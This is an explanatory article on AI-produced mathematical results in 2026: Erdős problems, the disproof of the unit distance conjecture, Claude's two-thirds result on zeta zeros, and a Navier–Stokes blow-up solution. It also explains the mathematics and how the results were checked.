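More than two thirds of the gradable answers were wrong even after the filter. Of the 63 that were technically correct, 50 solved an unintended reading of the problem, as one could "solve" Problem 728 by setting a equal to n. A proof assistant would not have flagged those 50, because their reasoning was valid.

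Most of the 13 weren't new either. Gemini had found a solution in the literature for five problems, and for three more it had worked out a proof that turned out to exist already. The other five results were apparently new, three of them partial and two complete.

The count of new solutions can only fall as people find older papers that already contain them. Feng and colleagues first counted six, but within a week of posting their study they reclassified Problem 935 as a rediscovery, which left five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* and an article in Quanta Magazine, both written months later, count only four.

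Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces the argument of an old proof in its training data without citing it. People can't distinguish this from a discovery by watching the model write out the proof step by step or by checking the proof.

A second DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. This time the agent wrote formal proofs of statements that volunteers and DeepMind staff had already put into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. The agent had clearly solved four of the seven, and whether it had solved a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two are still open because the agent proved only some of the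 parts or a variant.

### Tao's categories

Terence Tao started a public page to record what AI had contributed to the Erdős problems. It classifies a contribution by how much people did and by whether comparable work already existed. The page is no longer updated, and its last data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the problems in each category:

| Category | Meaning | Problems |
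|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | No significant human part, and no comparable literature found | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | No significant human part, but comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | No significant human part, and comparable literature known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human part | 116 |
| Literature search | AI helped to look for earlier work | 77 |
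| Formalisation | AI helped to write a formal proof of a listed result | 184 |
| Rewriting | AI helped with the exposition | 9 |
| Computation | AI helped with calculations | 3 |

The October claim wrongly described literature-search results as standalone ones. The first two rows differ only in whether anyone has found an older solution, so a problem moves from the first row to the second when somebody finds one.

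The page lists partial, incorrect and unverified results along with full solutions, and one problem can appear in several categories, so its 57 standalone entries don't represent 57 solved problems. It also doesn't record how many problems people tried without success, so the counts can't be used to calculate a success rate.

AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025 when Scientific American reported that most of this help had been literature search. By the end of June, however, collaboration between people and AI accounted for more problems than literature search did. Bloom was surprised that most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, rather than from the companies' own teams. He also complained about papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or ever would, in which AI had produced the proof, checked it and written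 the text.

### How difficult the problems were

The people closest to the early results largely agree with the objection that AI was solving problems nobody had cared enough to solve. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they had dealt with were open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Bloom writes that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten until his website popularised them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He had criticised the use of his list as a measure of AI progress, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance.

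The objection applies less to later results. In May 2026 Barreto and Price published a solution of Problem 1196 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others. The problem concerns the size of primitive sets, in which no number divides another, and Quanta Magazine counts the solution among the pair's more significant results. Bloom singles out three other problems that AI has solved, Problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183, and calls their solution "a watershed moment". All three were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them.

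Picking out the hardest successes afterwards could still exaggerate what AI can do, so Bloom chose difficult problems in advance. From the 652 open in August 2026, he selected those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He and Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI tested five models on 68 conjectures from this selection. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to produce a Lean proof or disproof without human guidance.

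A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. That is a success rate of only 3%, at an average cost of about $10,000 per solution, but even one success is strong evidence against the claim that AI can solve only neglected problems. Requiring a formal proof may also leave some successes uncounted, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of budget before it has built the background theory that Mathlib lacks.

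Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. This cost over $220,000 altogether. The model completed 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never solved, so spending more didn't help with most of the conjectures.

One of the five was Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. For n = 4, the powers of 2 (1, 2, 4 and 8) work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

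Mathematicians had reduced the largest member to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough, so the conjecture is false. The model proved this in two of its four attempts. The cheaper success took 27 hours and cost $405.

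## The disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Problem 90 on Bloom's list. Erdős posed the problem in 1946 and by 1995 was offering $500 for a proof or disproof. A 2005 reference book, which OpenAI quotes, describes it as perhaps the most famous and easiest to explain question in combinatorial geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and shapes.

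### The problem and its bounds

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points in the plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. A 3 by 3 grid with unit spacing has 12 such pairs, six along its rows and six along its columns. Nine points can also be arranged as three copies of an equilateral triangle with unit sides, shifted without rotating so that the three copies of each corner form another such triangle. Each point is then one unit from four others, which makes 18 pairs.

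Nobody can find the exact maximum for large n, so mathematicians ask how fast it grows. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n pairs of points one unit apart, but Erdős saw that a finer grid has more. With a spacing of 1/5, a point is one unit from the points five steps away along its row or column, and also from those three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point then has up to 12 partners instead of four. In a 16 by 16 grid, the number of pairs rises from 480 to 976.

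A spacing of 1/√65 allows 16 partners, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, but they make the unit distance span more grid steps, so more partners fall outside the grid. With the best choice of number, Erdős got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. Since c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

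Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In the usual form, the maximum is below n^1.001, or n to any other fixed power above 1, once n is large enough. In 1946 he had also proposed a sharper form, that the maximum is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C.

Mathematicians could prove only much weaker upper bounds than Erdős conjectured. Two unit circles cross at no more than two points, so at most two points can be at distance 1 from both of two given points. Erdős used this to prove an upper bound of order n^(3/2) on the number of unit distances among n points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since.

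### Where the new points come from

Erdős's grid is easier to generalise if the point (a, b) is treated as the complex number a + bi. When a and b are whole numbers, these complex numbers are called Gaussian integers. The step from one grid point to another is also a Gaussian integer, w. The step has length √m if ww̄ = m, where w̄ is the conjugate of w, obtained by replacing i with −i.

The steps come from prime numbers. In the Gaussian integers, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, both of length √65. Each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, so the number of points must grow by a factor of about that prime. As the primes get larger, each doubling requires a larger factor of points, and the gain in the exponent shrinks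 toward zero.

OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. For example, adding √3 to the Gaussian integers gives 13 four prime factors, in two mirror-image pairs. It also creates new steps of length √13, such as 2√3 + i, since 12 + 1 = 13. The degree D of a system is the number of whole-number coordinates each member needs, which is two for the Gaussian integers and four after adding √3. In a system of degree D, a suitable prime p splits into D/2 pairs of factors, so there are 2^(D/2) ways to choose one factor from each pair.

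These numbers no longer form a grid in the plane, because sums such as a + b√3 come arbitrarily close to each other. The construction therefore starts in a space of D dimensions. Changing √3 to −√3 gives each number a companion, and the two complex numbers together have four real coordinates. Plotted with these coordinates, the numbers form an evenly spaced lattice. The construction takes all the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps only the original complex number from each, which is a point in the plane.

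A step is useful only if it is short in every coordinate, since otherwise it leads out of the region. The model used number systems called CM fields, where a number that has length √p in one complex coordinate has length √p in all of them. The region then needs to be about √p wide in each of D dimensions, where D is the degree of the field. It holds roughly n = p^(D/2) points, each with about 2^(D/2) partners, or n^(log 2/log p). Raising D adds points without limit and leaves this exponent unchanged.

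### Why suitable number systems exist

This count leaves out two losses. First, numbers in large systems may not factorise uniquely, so a choice of prime factors may not correspond to an actual number. These choices fall into a finite number of classes, h, so some class contains at least 2^(D/2)/h choices, and comparing the choices within that class does produce actual numbers. Second, the lattice becomes sparser. A quantity called the discriminant controls both losses, and in most sequences of number systems it grows fast enough to cancel the gain.

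The proof requires number systems of ever higher degree in which the loss per dimension stays bounded and the chosen primes keep splitting. Their existence follows from a theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich about groups. The symmetries of these number systems form groups, which can be described by generators and relations between them. By the theorem, a group of the relevant kind with d generators and at most d²/4 relations is infinite, so the tower of number systems never ends.

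In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof with a small example. They build the tower from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and require 101 to split at every level. The tower is infinite because this construction has five generators and at most six relations, which is fewer than 5²/4 = 6.25.

The gain must still exceed the loss, and the model achieved this by using many primes at once. Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that one prime is enough if its factors may occur many times, because k copies of a pair of factors give k + 1 choices instead of two.

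The model's proof gave no explicit exponent, and the simplified version gives about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised the exponent to 1.014. By July the record was about 1.0358, according to *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) on Terence Tao's blog, What's new. Sawin also showed that this form of the argument can't get beyond about 1.243. The true exponent could lie anywhere from about 1.0358 to 1.333.

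The new construction beats Erdős's grid only for enormous sets of points. If one ignores lower-order terms, n^1.014 overtakes the grid's count when n has roughly 10²¹ digits. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* shows a small arrangement of the new type with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points.

Tao compares the construction with Erdős's and with a later one that came out of work with Anthropic's model Mythos and needs less number theory:

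| Construction | Number of primes | Degree | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | Grows | Fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos | Grows | Grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI | Fixed | Grows | n^(1 + c) |

The Mythos construction refutes only the sharper conjecture of 1946, because its extra term still shrinks to zero.

### The model, the prompt and the checking

OpenAI describes the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added system for searching through proofs. Staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI's announcement does not include the exact prompt, but OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* suggests that the prompt stated the sharper conjecture and left the model to decide whether to prove or refute it.

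That document is a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence of how the model worked. In its early pages, the model tries and rejects high-dimensional cubes, roots of unity, finite fields and several routes to a proof before concluding, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar, who wrote the companion paper with eight others, observed that most of the reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. He said the model moved through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically.

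Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The paper names no human authors, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out.

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing it, which it had not done with its mistaken claim of October 2025. One of them was Bloom, who had criticised that claim. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI chose for his knowledge of Golod–Shafarevich towers, wrote that he soon convinced himself the proof was correct.

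Human readers made these checks. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a formal proof of a weaker result. That proof is based on a one-page argument by Alpöge that refutes the sharper conjecture. The full result appears as a benchmark problem in Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*.

OpenAI later measured how often the model solves the problem. Understanding AI reports that it succeeds about half the time with the largest computing budget, so the first success was not a fluke. Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint.

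### How original the proof was

The disproof combined known ideas. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

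Combining them was harder than it looks in hindsight. Sawin explains that the natural generalisation is to pick one larger number system and let the number of primes grow, as Erdős did. Every choice of system gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from varying systems of bounded degree. He had also thought of raising the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

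Shankar thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood, who was more reserved, believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, though without that proof they had no reason to look. She also objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. A language model has in some sense seen all of that work, whereas a human author who left it out would presumably not have known about it.

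Timothy Gowers tried to make the proof's difficulty more precise by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. His hints include looking for a counterexample, and trying number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. He guessed that the full list would be fairly short. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, "without any hesitation", and he wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

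### Why a disproof can be easier than a proof

The conjecture covers every possible arrangement of points, so a proof has to rule out even arrangements that nobody has imagined, while a disproof needs only some that violate it. When Gowers first heard of the result, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say that this had happened.

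A proof of the conjecture would probably have needed a new idea. Tao points out that if the unit circle in the problem is replaced with a parabola, some arrangements reach n^(4/3). Any better upper bound must therefore use a property of the circle that the parabola lacks. Bloom thought some geometers would be disappointed that the disproof brought no powerful new geometric tools.

The conjecture concerns how fast the number of unit distances can grow as points are added, so counting them in a single arrangement could not refute it. The model had to prove that an infinite family of arrangements exists and that every member has enough unit distances, which took a general argument. The method has also proved useful elsewhere. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applies number fields to another problem and credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive idea.

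### Whether it was the first

OpenAI called this the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Gowers agreed, though he called the problem famous "in my mathematical circles at least". Noga Alon believes everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, but Shankar and Wood, both number theorists, had never come across it. It was much less widely known than the four-colour problem or the Riemann hypothesis.

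Earlier candidates for the milestone fail for other reasons. The computer that helped to prove the four-colour theorem did not find the argument, EQP was not a language model, and the Erdős problems that AI had solved in January were obscure. In May, humans chose the list of problems, checked the proof and improved the writing, but did not supply the argument. The label is therefore fair if "famous" means famous within a field.

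The model's reliability is hard to judge from this result. As Wood noted, the result doesn't show how often AI had claimed incorrect proofs, and OpenAI's announcement gives no success rate for the rest of the collection.

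## The August 2026 result on the zeros of the zeta function

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but had proved a weaker result on the way. The hypothesis is that all of the zeta function's infinitely many nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

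### The zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts as a sum over the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. For s = 1 the terms shrink too slowly, so the total grows without limit.

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same value:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

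The factor for 2 expands to 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …, and the factor for 3 expands to 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out all the factors gives each term of the original sum once, which is why facts about ζ are also facts about primes.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number a + bi, plotted as a point with horizontal coordinate a (the real part) and vertical coordinate b. There is exactly one natural way to extend ζ to the whole plane except s = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. Its other zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. The lowest one above the horizontal axis is at about 1/2 + 14.13i, and there are 29 between the axis and height 100.

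The Riemann hypothesis states that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function lies on the critical line, the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. Any zeros off the line would come in mirror-image pairs at the same height, so a zero with real part 0.4 would be paired with one with real part 0.6.

### How the zeros control the primes

There are 25 primes below 100. Near a large number t, about one number in log t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Integrating 1/log t up to 100 gives an estimate of about 30 primes. Up to a million, the same method gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498.

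Riemann found a formula for the difference. A correction for squares and higher powers of primes lowers the estimate for 100 from 30.1 to 25.7, and the zeros account for nearly all of the remaining 0.7. Each pair of zeros, a + bi and a − bi, adds a wave to the estimate. The height b determines how quickly the wave oscillates, and the real part a determines how quickly it grows, roughly like xᵃ. With enough waves, the smooth estimate turns into a staircase that goes up by one at each prime.

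If every zero has real part 1/2, the error stays close to √x. For a 100-digit x, about the first half of the digits in the estimated count are then correct. A zero with real part 0.9 would produce errors of around x^0.9, and only about the first tenth of the digits would be reliable.

Computers have checked more than twelve trillion zeros and found all of them on the line, but such evidence can mislead. For example, according to figures in plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, the integral overestimates the count of primes for every number up to 10¹⁹. But mathematicians have proved that it underestimates the count for some numbers near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

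### What share of the zeros is on the line

While the hypothesis was out of reach, mathematicians tried to prove it for as large a share of the zeros as they could. They count the zeros up to some height, work out what fraction is on the line, and ask what happens to this fraction as the height increases. The paper on the new result, Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), names the model as its author and traces the earlier records:

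| Year | Mathematicians | Share proved to be on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Hardy | Infinitely many zeros, but possibly 0% |
| 1942 | Selberg | More than 0%, with no figure given |
| 1974 | Levinson | 33.3% |
| 1989 | Conrey | 40% |
| 2011 | Bui, Conrey and Young | 41% |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | 41.7% |

Anthropic's figure of 41.6% is 5/12 truncated to one decimal place. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, gives the 2020 record as 41.7293%. All the records since 1974 used Norman Levinson's method, which multiplies the zeta function by a simpler function that damps its swings. Between 1989 and 2020, the method raised the record by less than two percentage points.

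Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not have proved the hypothesis, because the percentage is a limit. Perfect squares make up 10% of the numbers up to 100 and 0.1% of the numbers up to a million, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. In this sense 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, yet there are infinitely many squares. Zeros off the line could be just as rare, and a single one would make the hypothesis false. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that he saw no way to get from these methods to the hypothesis itself. Anthropic didn't expect the methods to lead to a proof either, and the proof in November took a different approach.

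### The idea of the proof

Claude's proof builds on an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and asked how many zeros are simple, meaning that they have multiplicity 1. A zero has multiplicity m if the function behaves near it the way xᵐ behaves near 0, and it counts as m zeros.

Let N be the number of zeros in some range of heights, counted this way. Montgomery used the primes to show that the squares of the multiplicities add up to at most (4/3)N, apart from errors that become negligible at large heights. If a zero has multiplicity m, then 2m − m² is 1 when the zero is simple and at most 0 otherwise. Adding this up over the distinct zeros shows that at least 2N − (4/3)N = (2/3)N of them are simple, apart from the same errors.

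The calculation from the primes gives a total over all pairs of zeros, but the argument needs only the pairs in which a zero is paired with itself. If all the zeros are on the line, one can drop the other pairs because they contribute nothing negative, but if some zeros are off the line, those pairs may contribute negative amounts. Aryan in 2022, and Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh in 2024, had shown that the calculation itself doesn't require the Riemann hypothesis. Goldston and Suriajaya then asked in print what would follow if someone could remove the hypothesis from the rest of the argument.

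Claude's proof treats all the zeros together, combining their contributions in one large matrix, a square table of numbers. The matrix has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, each with its own direction in space. A zero on the line contributes one positive direction, and a mirror-image pair off the line contributes one positive and one negative. The proof uses the primes to show that the eigenvalues add up to N and their squares add up to (4/3)N, wherever the zeros are.

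This is already enough to show that at least half of the zeros are on the line. Numbers with these two totals must include at least (3/4)N positive ones. Let s be the number of different zeros on the line and p the number of pairs off it. Then s + p is at least (3/4)N. Each pair is two zeros, so s + 2p is at most N. Therefore p is at most N/4, and s is at least N/2.

To reach two thirds, the proof uses a different inequality for each kind of eigenvalue x:

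- x² ≥ 2x − 1 for the directions that come from zeros on the line.
- x² ≥ 4x − 4 for the positive directions that come from pairs off the line.
- x² ≥ 4x for the negative directions.

Let A be the sum of the eigenvalues from zeros on the line, so that the others add up to N − A. Adding all the inequalities gives

(4/3)N ≥ 2A − s + 4(N − A) − 4p,

which rearranges to s ≥ (8/3)N − 2(A + 2p). Since A is at most the number of zeros on the line, A + 2p is at most N, and s is at least (2/3)N.

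This version assumes that the directions from different zeros don't interfere with each other. In the actual matrix they do, and the proof uses a theorem of John von Neumann to show that the final inequality still holds. Choosing better functions to define the matrix raises the result to 67.25%, and regrouping the terms shows that all these zeros are also simple. Claude estimates that any argument from the same information can reach at most about 68.2%.

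Most of the proof's ingredients were old. Enrico Bombieri had observed in 2000 that the number of negative directions equals the number of pairs of zeros off the line. In November 2026, Ye derived the same bound in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* from older work by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu, and asked whether someone could have found it 26 years before Claude. Maynard nevertheless thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one.

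### How Claude found it

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the model tried 650 ideas in a first session, and none worked.

Sumner began a second session by telling the model to resume. It went through the 106 ideas that had survived its earlier reviews and replied that none was even a partial proof. It added that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". Sumner pressed it to try anyway.

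From then on, the main copy of Claude did little mathematics itself. It wrote instructions for about 60 subagents, copies of the model that could see only their instructions and the files they were told to read. The subagents ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes.

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs without human editing, sorts the 60 launches by outcome. Thirty were attempts on the hypothesis that led nowhere, thirteen checked other subagents' work, and two produced the central ideas. Six more helped with other parts of the paper. The rest produced side results and tools, searched the literature or wrote the draft.

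The subagent that found the one-half result had been given a different task, which was to put an upper limit on the number of negative directions, and so on the number of zeros off the line. It found that the version of the negative count it could compute was always zero, which gave no information about the zeros, so it counted the positive directions instead. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* shows that this run took three and a half hours on the night of 3 August.

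The main copy told Sumner, "my prior is that it's wrong". It assigned three subagents to look for different kinds of error without reading each other's work. One checked whether the argument would also prove false results by trying it on functions for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false, and it did not. The reviewers found one real gap and repaired it. Other subagents proved a key step again from scratch and searched for earlier versions of the result, a search for which Claude downloaded 54 papers.

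Sumner then wrote, "Push it to 2/3". The main copy recommended an approach that did not work, but the subagent it had assigned found the sharper inequality after about three hours. Four minutes later a technical fault stopped the subagent in mid-sentence. The main copy found the proof among its files, checked it and restarted the subagent to finish the argument.

One reviewer was at least 99% confident in the new inequality but only about 40% confident in the whole result, because it had not examined the calculation from the primes. The draft was ready about 38 hours after the second session began. The main copy concluded that the next reader should be a person.

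### The checks by people and by Lean

Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, studied the proof and rederived the result themselves. Brian Conrey, who set the 1989 record, and Daniel Goldston, whose work the proof builds on, read the paper at short notice before Anthropic announced it.

Eric Easley of Anthropic worked with Claude on a formal proof in Lean. Its main statement is that, for any ε above zero, at least 2/3 − ε of the zeros between heights T and 2T are on the critical line once T is large enough. The statement uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so a reader can check its meaning in a few lines. The proof contains no `sorry` and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathlib lacked von Neumann's inequality and another theorem about matrices that the argument needs, so the project proved those too.

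The credit changed as people read the paper. The first version appeared on 10 August with Claude as sole author, and its acknowledgments call Sumner "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author". Three days later Anthropic posted a revision that gave Aryan more credit. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), a version dated 21 August, lists Alpöge and Furman as authors. It states that Claude discovered and wrote the argument, and that the two mathematicians verified it and take responsibility for it.

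Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine further confirmed the result in September with a simpler proof that replaces the matrix with a single inequality. He also proved that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line or both, a result not in Claude's paper. In Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*, he compares Claude to big machines that extract a treasure from an archaeological site. Humans dig carefully, he says, because they want to understand how the treasure got there.

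### What Sumner contributed

Anthropic describes Sumner's part as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and thinks this helped the model overcome its initial scepticism. That is plausible, but Anthropic reports no comparison with a run without encouragement.

From the session logs, his requests seem to have mattered at least as much. He asked for new directions when almost everything had failed, and the main copy then launched the subagent that found the one-half result. His request for two thirds led to the other decisive run, although the model had predicted that request three minutes earlier. He had also suggested three mathematical starting points early on, but none worked.

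The requests that mattered took no knowledge of number theory, but judging the result did. While the model was writing up the one-half result, Sumner asked whether the paper proved or disproved the Riemann hypothesis, and the model told him it did neither. He could ask Alpöge and Furman to judge the result. Someone with the same model but no such colleagues would have had a 26-page paper that only other copies of Claude had checked, and would have needed a formal proof or a willing expert to find out whether it was right.

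## The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a large group of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved, after the Poincaré conjecture. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents proved that a fluid can start at rest, move under a smooth outside force and reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced closely related results that he and Levent Alpöge had obtained with several companies' models.

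### The equations and what blow-up means

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the velocity at each point and p the pressure, then

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0.

The left side of the longer equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. It combines the change in velocity at a fixed point, ∂u/∂t, with the change the parcel undergoes because it moves to a place where the flow is different, (u · ∇)u. The right side adds up the forces on the parcel:

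- −∇p pushes it from high pressure towards low pressure.
- νΔu is friction with neighbouring parcels, which evens out differences in velocity. The number ν is the viscosity, which is higher for honey than for water.
- f is any force from outside, such as gravity or a propeller.

The equation ∇ · u = 0 makes the fluid incompressible, so squeezing it in one direction stretches it in another.

According to *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), the main mathematical difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u, because it makes the velocity affect its own evolution. This kind of feedback can make even a single number y infinite in finite time. If y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then y = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinite at time 1. Subtracting friction of y/2 from the growth rate delays this to about time 1.39. If y starts at 0.4 instead, the friction is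 stronger than the growth and y decays toward zero.

A smooth flow blows up if its maximum speed grows without limit in finite time. *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (2025) credits Jean Leray and Olga Ladyzhenskaya with ruling this out in two dimensions. In three dimensions, a spinning column of fluid can stretch along its axis, which makes it thinner and makes it spin faster, and nobody knew whether friction would always prevent blow-up.

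Conservation of energy doesn't rule out speeds that grow without limit. Suppose a whirling region shrinks to half its width while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy halves. Both (u · ∇)u and the friction term grow by a factor of eight, so friction doesn't become relatively stronger at small scales. A real fluid consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, but the equations treat it as continuous at every scale.

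### The four versions of the problem

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description for the Clay Mathematics Institute. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | Periodic box | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
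| C | Unbounded | Allowed, if smooth | Some smooth flow breaks down |
| D | Periodic box | Allowed, if smooth | Some smooth flow breaks down |

In a periodic box, fluid that leaves through one side comes back in through the opposite side.

Statements A and C could both be true, if fluids always stayed smooth without an external force but some force could make one blow up. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, which solved the problem as Fefferman had posed it but left open whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. The standfirst of Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls the force a "controversial loophole".

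The force has to stay smooth even at the moment of blow-up, which makes the loophole narrower than it sounds. Without that condition the problem would be trivial. One could choose any incompressible flow, calculate how far it is from satisfying the equations, and use the difference as the force f. The difficulty is finding a flow that blows up while this difference, called the residual, stays smooth. The individual terms of the equations become infinite, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

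### The programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. Opinion had begun to shift for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated such a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and the fluid appeared to blow up. A proof that strictly bounded all the numerical errors followed, and this computer-assisted approach came to dominate the field. However, Clay's problem concerns a fluid without walls, unlike the one in the cylinder.

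In his 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, developed a method that builds a flow in layers without using computers. It starts with a smooth flow and adds a faint ripple with a much shorter wavelength. As Tao describes it, the larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the larger flow. Just before the blow-up, the ripple takes over and amplifies the next, still finer one. Infinitely many layers, which Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", add up to a flow with a singularity.

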